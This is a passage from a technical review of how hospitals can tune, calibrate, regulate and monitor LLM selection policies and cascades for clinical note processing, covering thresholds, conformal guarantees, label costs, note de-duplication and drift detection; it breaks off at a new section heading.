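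ClinicLLM is an old clinical model with 109 million parameters and a 512-token limit. A hospital using a current model would be more likely to change the prompt than to retrain the model. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) took this approach to removing identifying details from 100 cancer notes at Texas Children's Hospital. With a general prompt based on US privacy law, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 identifiers, 61 of which were local, such as the abbreviation "TCH" and building names. Adding four categories of local identifier to the prompt recovered 48 of those 61.

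The new prompt also made the model remove more text it should have kept. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, fell from 0.881 to 0.807. Adding examples of text to keep raised precision to 0.829 while preserving most of the gain.

The researchers wrote the prompt after studying the model's errors on the same 100 notes, so the gain on new notes could be smaller. They also had 49 notes from another specialty at the same hospital, but ran only the general prompt on them. Nobody has tested the local prompts elsewhere. Still, the study is a good example of a failure that local knowledge can fix with little effort, and adding "deposits" to a keyword filter is a similar fix.

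It also exposed a problem with local labels. The models removed 414 items that the hospital's annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these and found that all were real identifiers. The team then corrected the labels in the ten notes with the most disagreement. On those notes, the general prompt found 97% of identifiers under the old labels but only 85% under the corrected ones. These notes exaggerate the problem because they were chosen for disagreement, but a hospital that tunes to its own labels will also tune to their omissions.

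Different types of document may also need separate tuning. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) found that language models were underconfident when extracting terms from drug labels and overconfident on radiology reports. A single threshold would have been too strict for the labels and too lenient for the reports.

### Moving only the threshold

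The simplest form of local tuning keeps the same models and scores and resets the threshold using a labelled random sample of the hospital's own notes. A new threshold can't repair a bad ranking. For example, hospitals could set the alert threshold of a well-known commercial sepsis model, but Hellmeier and colleagues point out that this did not adapt the model to each hospital's patients or standards of care. After COVID-19 changed the mix of patients, at least one large hospital had to switch the model off.

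Choosing a threshold takes many labels. Suppose a hospital checks 200 answers that the policy accepted and finds 6 errors. The measured error rate is 3%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%, so the true rate could be well below a 5% limit or clearly above it. The hospital would need to check about 1,100 accepted answers to narrow the interval to roughly one percentage point either side of 3%.

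Choosing among several thresholds makes this worse. Suppose a hospital compares ten thresholds that accept nearly the same 200 notes and picks the one with the fewest errors. Each threshold's 95% interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true error rate, so the chance that at least one of the ten misses could be as high as 50%. It will be lower in practice because the thresholds share most of their notes. The hospital can keep the chance of any miss to at most 5% by using a 99.5% interval for each threshold. Six errors in 200 notes then give an interval of about 0.7% to 8.1%.

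The same problem affects a simple threshold. A hospital that fixes one threshold in advance can show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% if it finds at most 4 errors in 200 accepted notes. If it tries ten thresholds and keeps the best, the limit drops to 2 errors.

Thresholds further apart have fewer accepted notes in common, and stricter thresholds accept fewer notes. If a strict threshold accepts only 100 of the labelled notes and 3 are wrong, the measured rate is again 3%, but the ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. The choice between two neighbouring thresholds can also depend on very few notes. If the stricter one escalates ten more notes, two of them errors, those ten are the only evidence for preferring it.

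Estimating the error rate of a threshold picked on the calibration notes is a statistical problem in its own right, as *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The easiest solution requires a second set of labelled notes on which to measure the threshold's error rate.

Checking whether the ranking still works also takes many labels. Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, calculates that with 100 events and a true ranking score of 0.8, the measured score will usually fall between 0.75 and 0.85. With 500 events, the range narrows to between 0.78 and 0.82. For a selection policy, an event is an error by the small model. If that model is wrong on 10% of notes, finding 100 errors takes about 1,000 labelled notes. According to Riley, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, many published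 external validation studies are too small to give reliable answers.

### Recalibrating the scores first

A hospital can also correct the scores before it sets a threshold. The lightest correction changes two numbers:

log-odds(new) = a + b × log-odds(old).

Changing a moves every probability up or down, while changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, which covers one New York health system, adjusting both generally worked better than adjusting only a. The model in that study was clinical, but the same formula applies to a policy's scores.

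Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts the labelled answers by score and fits the step function that best matches the observed errors without ever decreasing. Suppose four groups of 100 answers, from least to most uncertain, have error rates of 2%, 6%, 4% and 12%. Because the function can't fall from 6% to 4%, it assigns the middle two groups their average, 5%.

The UCCI cascade (Kotte, 2026) estimates the probability that a small model's answer is wrong. For each token in the answer, it takes the gap between the probabilities of the most likely token and the runner-up. It subtracts the average gap from 1 to get an uncertainty score, which isotonic regression converts into a probability of error. The policy escalates answers whose probability of error is above a threshold. The threshold is the one that escalates the fewest answers while meeting an accuracy target on a separate set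 of labelled examples.

Kotte proves that a threshold of this kind is the cheapest possible policy based on the uncertainty score, under three assumptions:

- the large model costs more than the small one;
- the large model is equally accurate whichever answers the policy escalates;
- the calibrated probabilities are correct.

The second assumption is the most doubtful in a hospital, where both models may fail on a badly copied or contradictory note. It held well in Kotte's test, where the large model's F1 was 0.928 on escalated queries and 0.932 overall. But that test used photo-library searches averaging six words rather than clinical notes.

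Calibration error fell from 0.12 to 0.03. The reported cost was 31% lower than using the large model for every query, and F1 was slightly lower (0.91 against 0.932). That saving looks too high because the cost formula omits the small model's cost for escalated queries, although the small model has to answer first to produce the score. The figures imply that about 53% of queries were escalated, and adding the small model's cost for those queries reduces the saving to about 13%.

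Kotte also concludes that calibration deserves more effort than tuning the threshold, which the evidence doesn't really support. Calibrating with a step function that never decreases can't reorder the answers, so apart from ties, any cut-off on the calibrated probability selects the same answers as some cut-off on the raw score. One of the rival policies in the test used the same raw score and still cost 5% more at the same F1, so something other than better calibration must explain the gap.

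Recalibration is more useful when a pipeline answers several kinds of question. For example, Mallick and Roy's small model was far too confident about bone invasion. A separate correction for that field would lower its probabilities to about 0.5, so a shared cut-off of 0.94 would escalate all of those answers. Each hospital would need its own correction, because the correction depends on how often the hospital's surgeons remove bone.

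Isotonic regression needs a lot of labels, though. UCCI used 22,500 to fit the staircase and another 15,000 to choose the threshold. In theory, its calibration error shrinks at worst with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error can take eight times as many. If the error in Kotte's test followed that rate exactly, it would be about 0.14 with 225 labels, higher than without recalibration. A hospital with a few hundred labels would probably do better with the two-number correction.

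### Borrowing from other hospitals

A hospital with few labels can combine them with results from elsewhere. Shahid (2026), in *When Average Calibration Fails*, tested this on brain scans from 20 institutions. The task was to mark the tumour tissue in a scan while missing no more than 10% of it on average. A lower threshold marks more tissue, so it misses less tumour but includes more healthy brain.

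A single threshold set on the pooled scans met the target on average but missed it at 8 of the 20 institutions. At the worst institution, it missed 17.8% of the tumour tissue. Setting a separate threshold at each institution cut the number that missed the target to between one and two on average. But the marked areas averaged 83 times the size of the tumour, because institutions with only a few scans could meet the target only by marking almost everything. For a selection policy, the equivalent would be sending nearly every note to a person.

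Shahid's solution is to blend the two. For each possible threshold, an institution's estimated error is

w × local error + (1 − w) × pooled error, where w = n / (n + n₀),

plus a correction for small samples. Here n is the number of local labels, and n₀ controls how strongly the estimate leans on the other institutions. With n₀ at 19, an institution with 23 scans gives its own results a weight of 55%, while one with 3 gives them 14%. This setting led to about three failures, with marked areas twice the size of the tumour.

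An average of the local thresholds that weighted each institution equally did about as well, with about two failures and areas 2.3 times the tumour's size. Shahid also chose n₀ partly by its results on the test scans, which biases the results in favour of the blended method. At an institution with three test scans, one difficult scan can look like a failure of the threshold. The experiment is still good evidence that a pooled threshold can work well enough on average but badly at particular hospitals, though it is weaker evidence for any one way of blending.

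To do this for notes, hospitals would only have to share their error rate at each threshold, so no patient text would leave the hospital. Borrowing helps most when the other hospitals' notes are similar to the local ones. The added notes failed in ClinicLLM, which is a reason to test a blended threshold on recent local notes before relying on it.

### What a guarantee promises

Conformal methods and risk control set a threshold in a way that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a version that suits a cascade. Let α be the highest acceptable error rate among accepted answers and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The method chooses a threshold so that

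P(error rate among accepted answers > α) ≤ δ.

The probability refers to chance in which notes were drawn for the calibration sample. Suppose 100 hospitals with identical kinds of notes each calibrated a threshold on their own sample, with α at 5% and δ at 10%. On average, no more than ten would have a true error rate above 5%, and none would know whether it was one of them. The guarantee doesn't cover any particular patient, question or ward, or the stronger model's errors on escalated notes. It also doesn't limit how many notes the policy escalates.

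The method tests candidate thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient, stops at the first failure, and keeps the most lenient one that passed. Because it stops at the first failure, it can test ten thresholds without the stricter limits needed when a hospital picks the best of ten. However, the strictest threshold must already accept a fair number of labelled notes. If it accepts only 20, even zero errors can't show that the error rate is below 5%, so the search would end immediately.

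The choice of statistical test makes a large difference when there are few labels. For 6 errors in 200 accepted notes and δ at 10%, an exact test for right-or-wrong answers gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 5.2%. The two standard formulas in Kotte's paper, which also cover partly correct answers, give 9.5% and 11.7%. To certify a 5% limit, a hospital would need about 600 error-free accepted notes with the cruder formula, compared with 45 with the exact test.

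Another common guarantee is weaker. *CARE* (2026), which applies it to medical summaries, states the rule as

(total loss on n calibration notes + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

For a cascade, the loss could be 1 if the policy accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With 200 notes and α at 5%, the rule allows 9 such errors. The rule keeps the expected loss on the next note within α, averaged over the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. With the threshold from one particular sample, the expected loss can exceed α.

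The small model's error rate determines the minimum share of notes that any policy must escalate to meet an error target. If the model is wrong on a share μ of notes and the target error rate among accepted answers is α, even a policy that escalated only errors would have to escalate at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all notes. At the receiving hospital in the earlier 1,000-note example, μ was 16%, so meeting a 3% target would have required escalating at least 13.4% of notes. The policy escalated 12%, so it would have missed the target whichever notes it chose. A hospital can calculate this minimum before tuning its policy.

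All these guarantees assume that later notes are exchangeable with the calibration notes, meaning that if someone shuffled the two sets together, the order would carry no information about which notes were which. A new template breaks this assumption at once, so the guarantees no longer apply. Suppose a policy accepts wrong answers on 3% of notes, and then a tenth of the notes switch to a format on which it always accepts a wrong answer. The overall rate rises to 12.7%.

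Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate on the new data was above the target, and the thresholds missed the target in 14. The datasets contained general text, and the cases were deliberately hard. A version that adjusted the threshold after each answer also missed the target in 14 cases, but that result may be weak evidence about such methods because the rule, as printed, lowers the threshold after too many errors, which would make the policy accept more answers.

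Outside medicine, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) found that fixed thresholds on language models' use of software tools failed more often as the data moved further from the calibration data. It suggests estimating the size of the shift and recalibrating when the fixed threshold is about to exceed its error limit. To do this, a hospital would need to monitor for shift between validations.

A guarantee can also hold on average but fail badly for one group. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) reports an extreme case from two collections of intensive care data. The method produced a set of possible outcomes for each patient, using separate thresholds for survival and death. Among patients the model placed in the lowest-risk third, the sets included the true outcome for 0% of those who died in one collection and 1.5% in the other. Calibrating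 by risk group as well raised this to about 90%. *Fixing the Leaky Pipe* raises the related concern that calibrating to local outcomes can make a model's predictions reflect existing inequalities in care.

### Hospitals with few labels and few staff

Separate thresholds for different groups need more labels, and small hospitals have the fewest. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) explains that conformal triage can't clear any patient as low-risk if there are too few labelled positives to set a threshold. Under its formula, limiting missed positives to 5% requires at least 19 labelled positives. Finding that many means labelling about 63 notes at a cancer centre where 30% of patients have metastases, and about 630 at a general hospital where 3% do.

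Staff time may be harder to find than notes. In the GPT-4 study described earlier, a trained clinician needed 15 to 20 minutes per record. At that rate, labelling 200 records takes 50 to 67 hours, and labelling 1,100 takes at least 275 hours. Labelling a single short note would be quicker, but a hospital that relabels notes after every template change still needs someone whose job includes labelling.

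A small hospital can reduce the work by checking a threshold that has already passed tests elsewhere instead of choosing its own. If it finds no errors in 59 accepted answers, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. This check takes 15 to 20 hours at the same rate. However, good policies often fail such a strict test. A policy with a true error rate of 2% would pass only about 30% of the time. If the hospital checked 200 answers and allowed up to 4 errors, the same policy would pass about 63% of the time.

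Corrections made during routine review also provide labels, but only for escalated notes, not for the answers the policy accepted. Hospitals that use the same record system and templates could also label notes together. Small hospitals could then share a threshold and each check it on a modest sample, which partly answers Swaminathan and colleagues' objection to 5,000 separate studies.

The objection still counts against requiring full local tuning everywhere. A hospital that uses 100 labels to pick the best of ten thresholds may well end up with a worse threshold than the one it was given. Such a hospital would probably do better to keep the tested threshold, check it locally, and send more notes to a person if the check fails.

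### What the rules require

Whether a hospital may change a threshold depends partly on whether the pipeline is a medical device. In the United States, software generally counts as one if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes administrative software. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis for the advice themselves. Device law usually won't cover a pipeline that fills in a cancer registry, finds patients for a study or suggests billing codes, but it may cover one that reads notes and warns of sepsis.

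Changing a device's threshold can require a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration. The agency's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, lets a developer avoid this by describing changes in advance. The plan must set out the changes, how the developer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can include changes that differ between sites, so it could cover a separate threshold for each hospital. But the plan binds the manufacturer and gives hospitals no right to make their own changes. Hellmeier and colleagues note that a hospital can stop using a device that performs badly but can't fine-tune it alone.

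The US health department's certification rules for record systems apply to the systems' developers, not to hospitals. Under a 2024 rule known as HTI-1, a developer that supplies a predictive tool with a certified system must let users see how the tool was built and tested, including results on external data and, where they exist, on local data. The rule does not cover a pipeline that a hospital builds itself or buys separately from another company. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the disclosure requirements, so a hospital would be wise to write them into its contract with the developer.

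The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The two organizations ask hospitals to find out how a tool was tested, check whether the test data resembled their own patients, and keep monitoring the tool in use. The guidance covers some administrative tools that device law does not, but it is voluntary.

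In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The Act requires developers to test such systems for accuracy and robustness. Hospitals must follow the instructions for use, arrange human oversight and monitor the system. Where they control the input data, they must also make sure it suits the system's purpose. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties. Changes the developer planned and had assessed in advance don't count as substantial, so here too it is safer to tune thresholds within a planned range.

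Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's existing device rules still apply to medical software during the delay.

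A registry pipeline like the one that looks for metastatic throat cancer would usually fall outside both the device rules and the Act's high-risk category. Privacy law still governs how it handles patients' notes, but no regulator would normally check its threshold before the hospital started using it.

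## The case for relying less on tuned selection

A hospital that sends every note to one strong model has no escalation threshold to tune, test or defend to a regulator. This is the main appeal of relying less on tuned rules. Some people would drop routers and cascades, while others would keep them but make notes from different hospitals more alike before any policy processes them.

In the 1,000-note example, using the strong model for every note would produce 20 errors at either hospital if its error rate stayed at 2%. The cascade produced 34 errors at the source hospital and 98 at the receiving one. But it is only an assumption of the example that the strong model is equally accurate on both hospitals' notes. A strong model alone is also not always the most accurate choice. L2D-Clinical was more accurate than GPT-5-nano alone because ClinicalBERT got some items right that GPT-5-nano got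 wrong.

Dropping the cascade also leaves some selection in place. Someone still has to choose the model, and a patient's record may not fit into it. The figures in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* imply an average of about 465,000 tokens per record at Stanford. The study's model could process a million tokens at once. For longer records, the team fed in the notes in batches for one task and kept only the most recent text for another. Either rule could work differently at a hospital with longer notes.

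### Systems that held up on unfamiliar notes

A Japanese study offers some support for the idea that larger models cope better with unfamiliar notes, although it didn't compare real notes from two hospitals. Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, trained models to mark disease names in published case reports, then tested them on other case reports and on progress notes. For the progress notes, ten physicians from different institutions each rewrote the same ten exam-style cases in the style they use at work. The test therefore covered differences in document type and personal style, but not differences in record systems or text copied forward over a long stay.

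| Model | F1 on case reports (familiar) | F1 on progress notes (unfamiliar) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 73.7 | 59.8 | −13.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 78.4 | 69.8 | −8.6 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 49.5 | 47.7 | −1.8 |

GPT-4o was not trained on either set, so its small drop suggests that the progress notes were only slightly harder in themselves. Most of the other two models' losses probably came from fitting the case reports too closely. When Shimizu and colleagues trained on progress notes and tested on case reports, the losses were larger still, at 24.2 points for BERT and 14.7 for Llama.

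Both tuned models beat GPT-4o even on unfamiliar notes, so its stability didn't make it the best choice. But GPT-4o is an old model, and an answer counted only if it covered exactly the same characters as the annotators' label, a convention the tuned models had a chance to learn.

Llama's scores varied little between physicians and much more between clinical cases. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that rewording alone had little effect on a large model's summaries.

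The reports in a European study differed far more, since they were in three languages. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested fifteen open-weight models on pathology and radiology reports from the Netherlands, England and the Czech Republic. Only one task, on soft-tissue tumours, used reports from two hospitals. The best average score on that task was 0.76 for the English reports and 0.70 for the Dutch ones. Human annotators also agreed less with each other on the Dutch reports (0.68 against 0.73), so the gap may not be due to the models. Scores varied a lot between fields. They were 0.92 and 0.90 for the tumour's location, but 0.83 and 0.61 for its grade.

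This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because the team did not take a fixed system from one hospital and test it at another. They wrote prompts for each task. The two best scores came from different models and prompt styles. Each was the best of 90 combinations, chosen using the same reports that produced its score. The study shows that a hospital can probably find a set-up that works on its own reports, which is closer to an argument for local tuning.

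Its results on model size give stronger support for dropping the cascade. With the best prompt for each, models of 4 to 40 billion parameters averaged 0.77 and those above 150 billion averaged 0.78. If a mid-sized model does nearly as well as a very large one, there is little reason to build a policy for choosing between them. This reasoning does not extend to models below 4 billion parameters, which averaged only 0.57.

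An older classifier for heart surgery also held up at other hospitals, though all of them belonged to the same health system. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, trained a BERT model on operation reports from the Cleveland Clinic's main campus. On common procedures, its F1 was 0.886 there, and 0.924 and 0.887 at two sister hospitals. The reports were similar in length, averaging 580 words at the main campus and 601 and 585 at the others. But bypass operations made up 35% of cases at the main campus and about 46% elsewhere, and some surgeons worked only at the sister hospitals. Lee and colleagues think the quality of the notes varied a good deal between the sites, but using a single type of document probably limited the differences. The comparison between hospitals left out rare procedures,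 which had an average F1 of only 0.30 in the main test.

### Mapping headings and note types

The heart surgery pipeline's selection policy worked at all three hospitals. A filter looked for section headings and kept the sections on indications, findings, anaesthesia and the procedure. It treated all the text between one recognised heading and the next as a single section, so at a hospital with different headings, it would merge a section it didn't recognise into the one before. If an unfamiliar heading such as "Operation in detail" came straight after a list of staff names, the filter would delete the surgeon's whole account along with the names.

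One remedy is to translate every hospital's headings and note types into a common scheme before filtering. For example, a table could list "Interval hx" as history and "Dismissal Summary" as a discharge summary. Lee and colleagues point to two public resources for standardising data: OMOP, a common layout for hospital databases, and the UMLS, which links different terms for the same medical concept.

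The translation table then has to be tuned too, with an entry for every heading and a default for unlisted headings. It also can't fix text that is in an unexpected place, such as the stock sentence that Fu and colleagues found under ten different headings.

A common scheme can erase distinctions too. The heart surgery registry had changed its questions over the years, so Lee and colleagues mapped all its versions onto one list and filled the remaining blanks with "no", which treats a procedure that nobody recorded as one that didn't happen. Shared templates would standardise the notes as they are written, but Lee and colleagues warn that surgeons may then leave out details the template has no place for.

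### Removing repeated text

TRACE, the system described in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, removes template text and repeated passages. It works in two stages:

1. The first stage uses data that the Epic record system stores about which templates and earlier notes supplied text to each note. TRACE compares the note with those sources and finds matching passages of at least 50 characters. It deletes the template passages and keeps only the first copy of the copied ones.
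2. The second stage works without those data. It deletes any sentence or paragraph of at least 50 characters that appears in more than five patients' notes. If a passage recurs within one patient's notes, it keeps the first copy.

On the complete records of 1,000 Stanford patients, TRACE cut the text by 47.3%. Accuracy hardly changed when Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted facts from the shortened notes. Average F1 rose by 0.004 for liver transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for obstetric patients. Two physicians reviewed a sample of the passages that TRACE had marked for deletion as template text, and judged that clinicians had typed between 0.3% and 6.6% of the characters.

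These tests don't show that TRACE helps a system move between hospitals, a question the paper leaves to future work. TRACE could also make two hospitals' notes less alike. It removed 30% of the text from inpatient notes at Stanford but only 12% from the Boston notes in MIMIC-III, which lack the Epic data. Part of that gap may be due to MIMIC's smaller collection of notes, in which fewer passages recur. Whatever the cause, uneven removal would create a new difference between the hospitals for a policy that uses text length, as L2D-Clinical does.

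The first item of the plan in Note B, which contains the outdated "NED", shows how this could happen. At 53 characters, it is just long enough for the first stage to catch, so the statement would remain only in the December note, where it was true. At a hospital without the Epic data, TRACE would keep it in the June note, because each of its sentences is too short and the paragraph also contains new text.

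TRACE can also delete findings. "No evidence of metastatic disease in the chest, abdomen or pelvis" is long enough to qualify, and at any large hospital more than five patients will have it in their notes. If TRACE deleted it, a clear scan would look the same as no scan in the registry. TRACE would probably also delete the stock sentences about dressing and bathing that Fu and colleagues found. The five-patient threshold is much easier to reach at a hospital with three million patients than at one with ten thousand, so the same setting would delete more at the larger hospital.

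The 50-character minimum seems to matter less. Changing it to 25 or 75 moved the share of text removed only between 49.0% and 45.1%.

A hospital that adopts TRACE should still expect to retune any thresholds later in its pipeline. In models that predicted readmission at Stanford, the cleaned notes raised the odds of catching a true readmission by 25% but lowered the odds of correctly clearing other patients by 23%. In models that predicted heavy bleeding after childbirth, the odds of catching a true case fell and the odds of correctly clearing other patients rose. F1 changed little in both cases, so a hospital that tracked only F1 could miss a change in the number of false alarms.

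### Extracting fixed variables

A more drastic option is to reduce every note to the same list of variables and use a conventional model to make the decision. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes such a system for children with suspected appendicitis. A language model fills in variables such as temperature, white cell count and the width of the appendix on ultrasound. A checker then blanks out implausible values, and XGBoost, a model made of many small decision trees, estimates the risk. Bateni and Abdolali trained XGBoost on data from patients in Regensburg, Germany, then compared the whole system with language models that made the diagnosis directly.

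| System and hospital | Appendicitis cases caught | Other patients correctly cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed variables and XGBoost, Regensburg | 97.7% | 75.9% | 85.1% |
| Fixed variables and XGBoost, Düsseldorf | 93.5% | 39.4% | 80.7% |
| OpenAI o3-pro alone, Regensburg | 91.9% | 62.9% | 75.2% |
| OpenAI o3-pro alone, Düsseldorf | 70.9% | 77.5% | 72.4% |

The share of other patients whom the hybrid system correctly cleared nearly halved in Düsseldorf. Poor extraction is unlikely to be the main cause, because XGBoost showed a similar fall, from 82.6% to 46.5%, when it used the hospitals' original tables and no text. Fixed variables can remove differences in wording, but differences in patients and care remain. The hybrid's published Düsseldorf results are identical to those of another model, LightGBM, on the original tables, so they may be a copying error.

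The accuracy of o3-pro barely changed, but only because a drop in false alarms offset a large rise in missed cases. So using one language model didn't give stable behaviour either.

None of this tested how the system handles differences in writing style between hospitals, because Bateni and Abdolali generated all the notes from the tables with a single template and had a small language model reword them. They did test a change of order by swapping the two halves of each note. In Regensburg, this cut o3-pro's accuracy from 75.2% to 51.5% and the hybrid's from 85.1% to 80.7%, which is a reason to doubt that a capable model will ignore the order of sections. In Düsseldorf, however, the same change raised o3-pro's accuracy to 79.4%. The small model had also reworded the swapped notes afresh, so order was not the only difference.

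The system can use only the variables on its list, so a parent's account of a recent fall would never reach XGBoost. The checker adds its own settings, such as a permitted white cell count of 3 to 50 billion per litre. If a hospital writes the count as 7,700 per microlitre, which equals 7.7 billion per litre, the checker would blank it out unless the extraction step had converted the units.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, left the records unchanged and penalised a model during training for retaining information that identified the hospital. At a hospital left out of training, the ranking score rose from 0.819 to 0.842. The gain is modest, the study used mixed patient records rather than notes alone, and the method has two penalty weights to tune.

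### Prompts and schemas are settings too

A single strong model still needs a prompt and a schema, which lists the fields to fill in and the answers allowed. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) varied both on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. The three prompts covered the same information, but one gave continuous instructions, one told the model to quote the evidence first, and one was a questionnaire. Murin ran each prompt on a large and a small version of GPT-5.4.

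One field was the main reason for admission, with 47 options. Changing the prompt changed the large model's answer on about 12% of notes and the small model's on 26% to 32%. Changing the model while keeping the same prompt changed the answer on 46% to 48% of notes.

The second result partly supports using a single model. The small model put 44% of its labels into vague categories such as "other", compared with 26% for the large one. If a cascade combined the two, the hospital's admission statistics would depend on its escalation rate. Two hospitals with identical patients could report different reasons for admission just because one escalated more notes.

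But using one model offers this consistency only while the model stays the same. Companies regularly retire old versions, and a new version may sort the same notes differently. Murin recommends staying on a fixed version or running a model locally, and repeating the comparison after any change.

The schema caused a different problem by letting the models answer "not documented" to 17 yes-or-no questions. Of all the disagreements between prompts, 69% were between "no" and "not documented", and only 2% were between "yes" and "no". Merging "no" with "not documented" therefore removes most of the disagreement, but it also hides whether a clinician had considered the question. This probably doesn't matter for a registry that counts only positive cases, but a study of whether doctors ask about falls needs the distinction. The distinction also depends on the notes, since a template that prints "no"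 for every unticked box would produce more negatives from the same patients.

These are measures of consistency, not accuracy. Nobody labelled the notes, so two prompts could agree on a wrong answer. All the notes came from one hospital, and a prompt's effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

### When a cascade stops being worth its risk

Using a strong model for everything can be slow and may require expensive hardware. Spaanderman and colleagues ran their models on between one and sixteen high-end graphics processors for most tasks. A prompt with three worked examples averaged 4.5 seconds per report, while a series of linked questions averaged 37.6 seconds. A hospital without such machines would have to send its text to an outside company, which many hospitals can't do. Those hospitals may realistically have to use a mid-sized local model, which did well on these reports but may do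 worse on long, contradictory notes.

Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on the price of the strong model and the harm from the cascade's extra errors. Let p be the strong model's price per note, q the small model's price, and r the escalation rate. Let d be the cascade's error rate minus the strong model's, and h the cost of one error. Using the strong model for everything costs p per note. The cascade costs q + rp, plus dh for its extra errors. The two are equal when

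p = (q + dh) / (1 − r).

If the strong model costs less than this, the cascade isn't worth its risk.

The prices in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, from September 2026, were $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $0.75 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At those prices, a discharge summary of 2,175 tokens costs 2.2 cents to process with GPT-6 Astra and 0.16 cents with Gemini 3.8 Flash, excluding the instructions and the answer. Suppose these two models had the error rates in the 1,000-note example, and each error cost only $1 to correct.

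At the source hospital, r is 20% and d is 1.4 percentage points, so the break-even price is (0.0016 + 0.014) / 0.80, or about 2.0 cents. The strong model costs slightly more than that, so the cascade is barely worth using. At the receiving hospital, r is 12% and d is 7.8 points, which raises the break-even price to about 9 cents and makes the strong model alone a much better value. If each error cost $5, the cascade would be the worse choice at both hospitals.

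The result changes when the model has to process a whole record. At 465,000 tokens, one question costs $4.65 with the strong model and $0.35 with the small one. Even with the receiving hospital's error rates, using the strong model for everything would save money only if each error cost more than about $48. If removing repeated text nearly halved the record without affecting the error rates, that threshold would fall to about $25. A hospital that searches entire records therefore has a much stronger financial reason to keep some form of selection than one with short notes, which can give up its cascade fairly cheaply.

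A hospital can find p, q and r on its bills. To find d, it has to run both systems on the same labelled notes from its own patients, and repeat the comparison when the notes or the models change.

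## The case for monitoring a policy in use

The main argument for monitoring is that a hospital often isn't told when its notes or models change, so it may not know when to repeat such a comparison. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppliers of AI scribes frequently update their products without an announcement. Tests before release can't include a template that nobody has written yet, so a hospital needs a way to notice failures while the policy is running.

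Hardly anyone objects to monitoring, but its practicality depends on whether a hospital can detect a failure without labelling new notes. If so, monitoring takes little staff time, and even a small hospital could rely on it. Otherwise, it needs the same scarce staff as local tuning. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), a position paper, describes a trade-off between reducing false alarms, detecting failures faster, using fewer labels and getting more detail about particular groups of patients. A hospital usually has to give up some of one to get more of another.

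### Watching the notes

The simplest monitors track figures such as the length of each note, the share of notes with each expected heading, and the share that the filter keeps. The hospital should compare these figures with those from the notes used to tune the policy, not with last month's. At the Portland hospital, the median outpatient note grew by 60% in nine years. That is less than half a percent a month, so a month-to-month comparison would probably never have raised an alarm.

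A filter can also lose many relevant notes with little change in the total number it keeps. In the earlier keyword example, the filter kept 95 of the 100 relevant notes at the source hospital but only 80 at the receiving one. If each hospital has 1,000 notes and the filter also keeps 55 irrelevant ones at each, the share of notes kept falls from 15% to 13.5%, well within the normal variation for samples of that size.

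A classifier can detect differences between old and new notes that nobody thought to count. The hospital must first remove dates, because the classifier could otherwise rely on the year. It then labels each note as old or new, which takes no clinical judgement, trains a model to tell the two apart, and tests it on notes it has not seen. If the notes have not changed, the model will be right about half the time on a test set that is half old and half new. Guessing would get at least 120 of 200 such notes right only about 3 times in 1,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation for a score that high. Even with dates removed, one new line in a template's footer could produce a perfect score.

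Another method uses text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. The hospital can measure how far each new note lies from the average of the old ones. It can also calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares similarity within and between the two groups:

MMD² = average similarity among old notes + average similarity among new notes − 2 × average similarity between old and new.

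If the three averages are 0.80, 0.82 and 0.76, the result is 0.10. To check whether this is unusual, the hospital repeatedly pools the old and new notes, splits them at random and recalculates the result. Embeddings can reflect changes in meaning as well as wording, but each contains hundreds of numbers or more, which, according to the position paper, increases the number of notes a test needs.

### A monitor that learns what to look for

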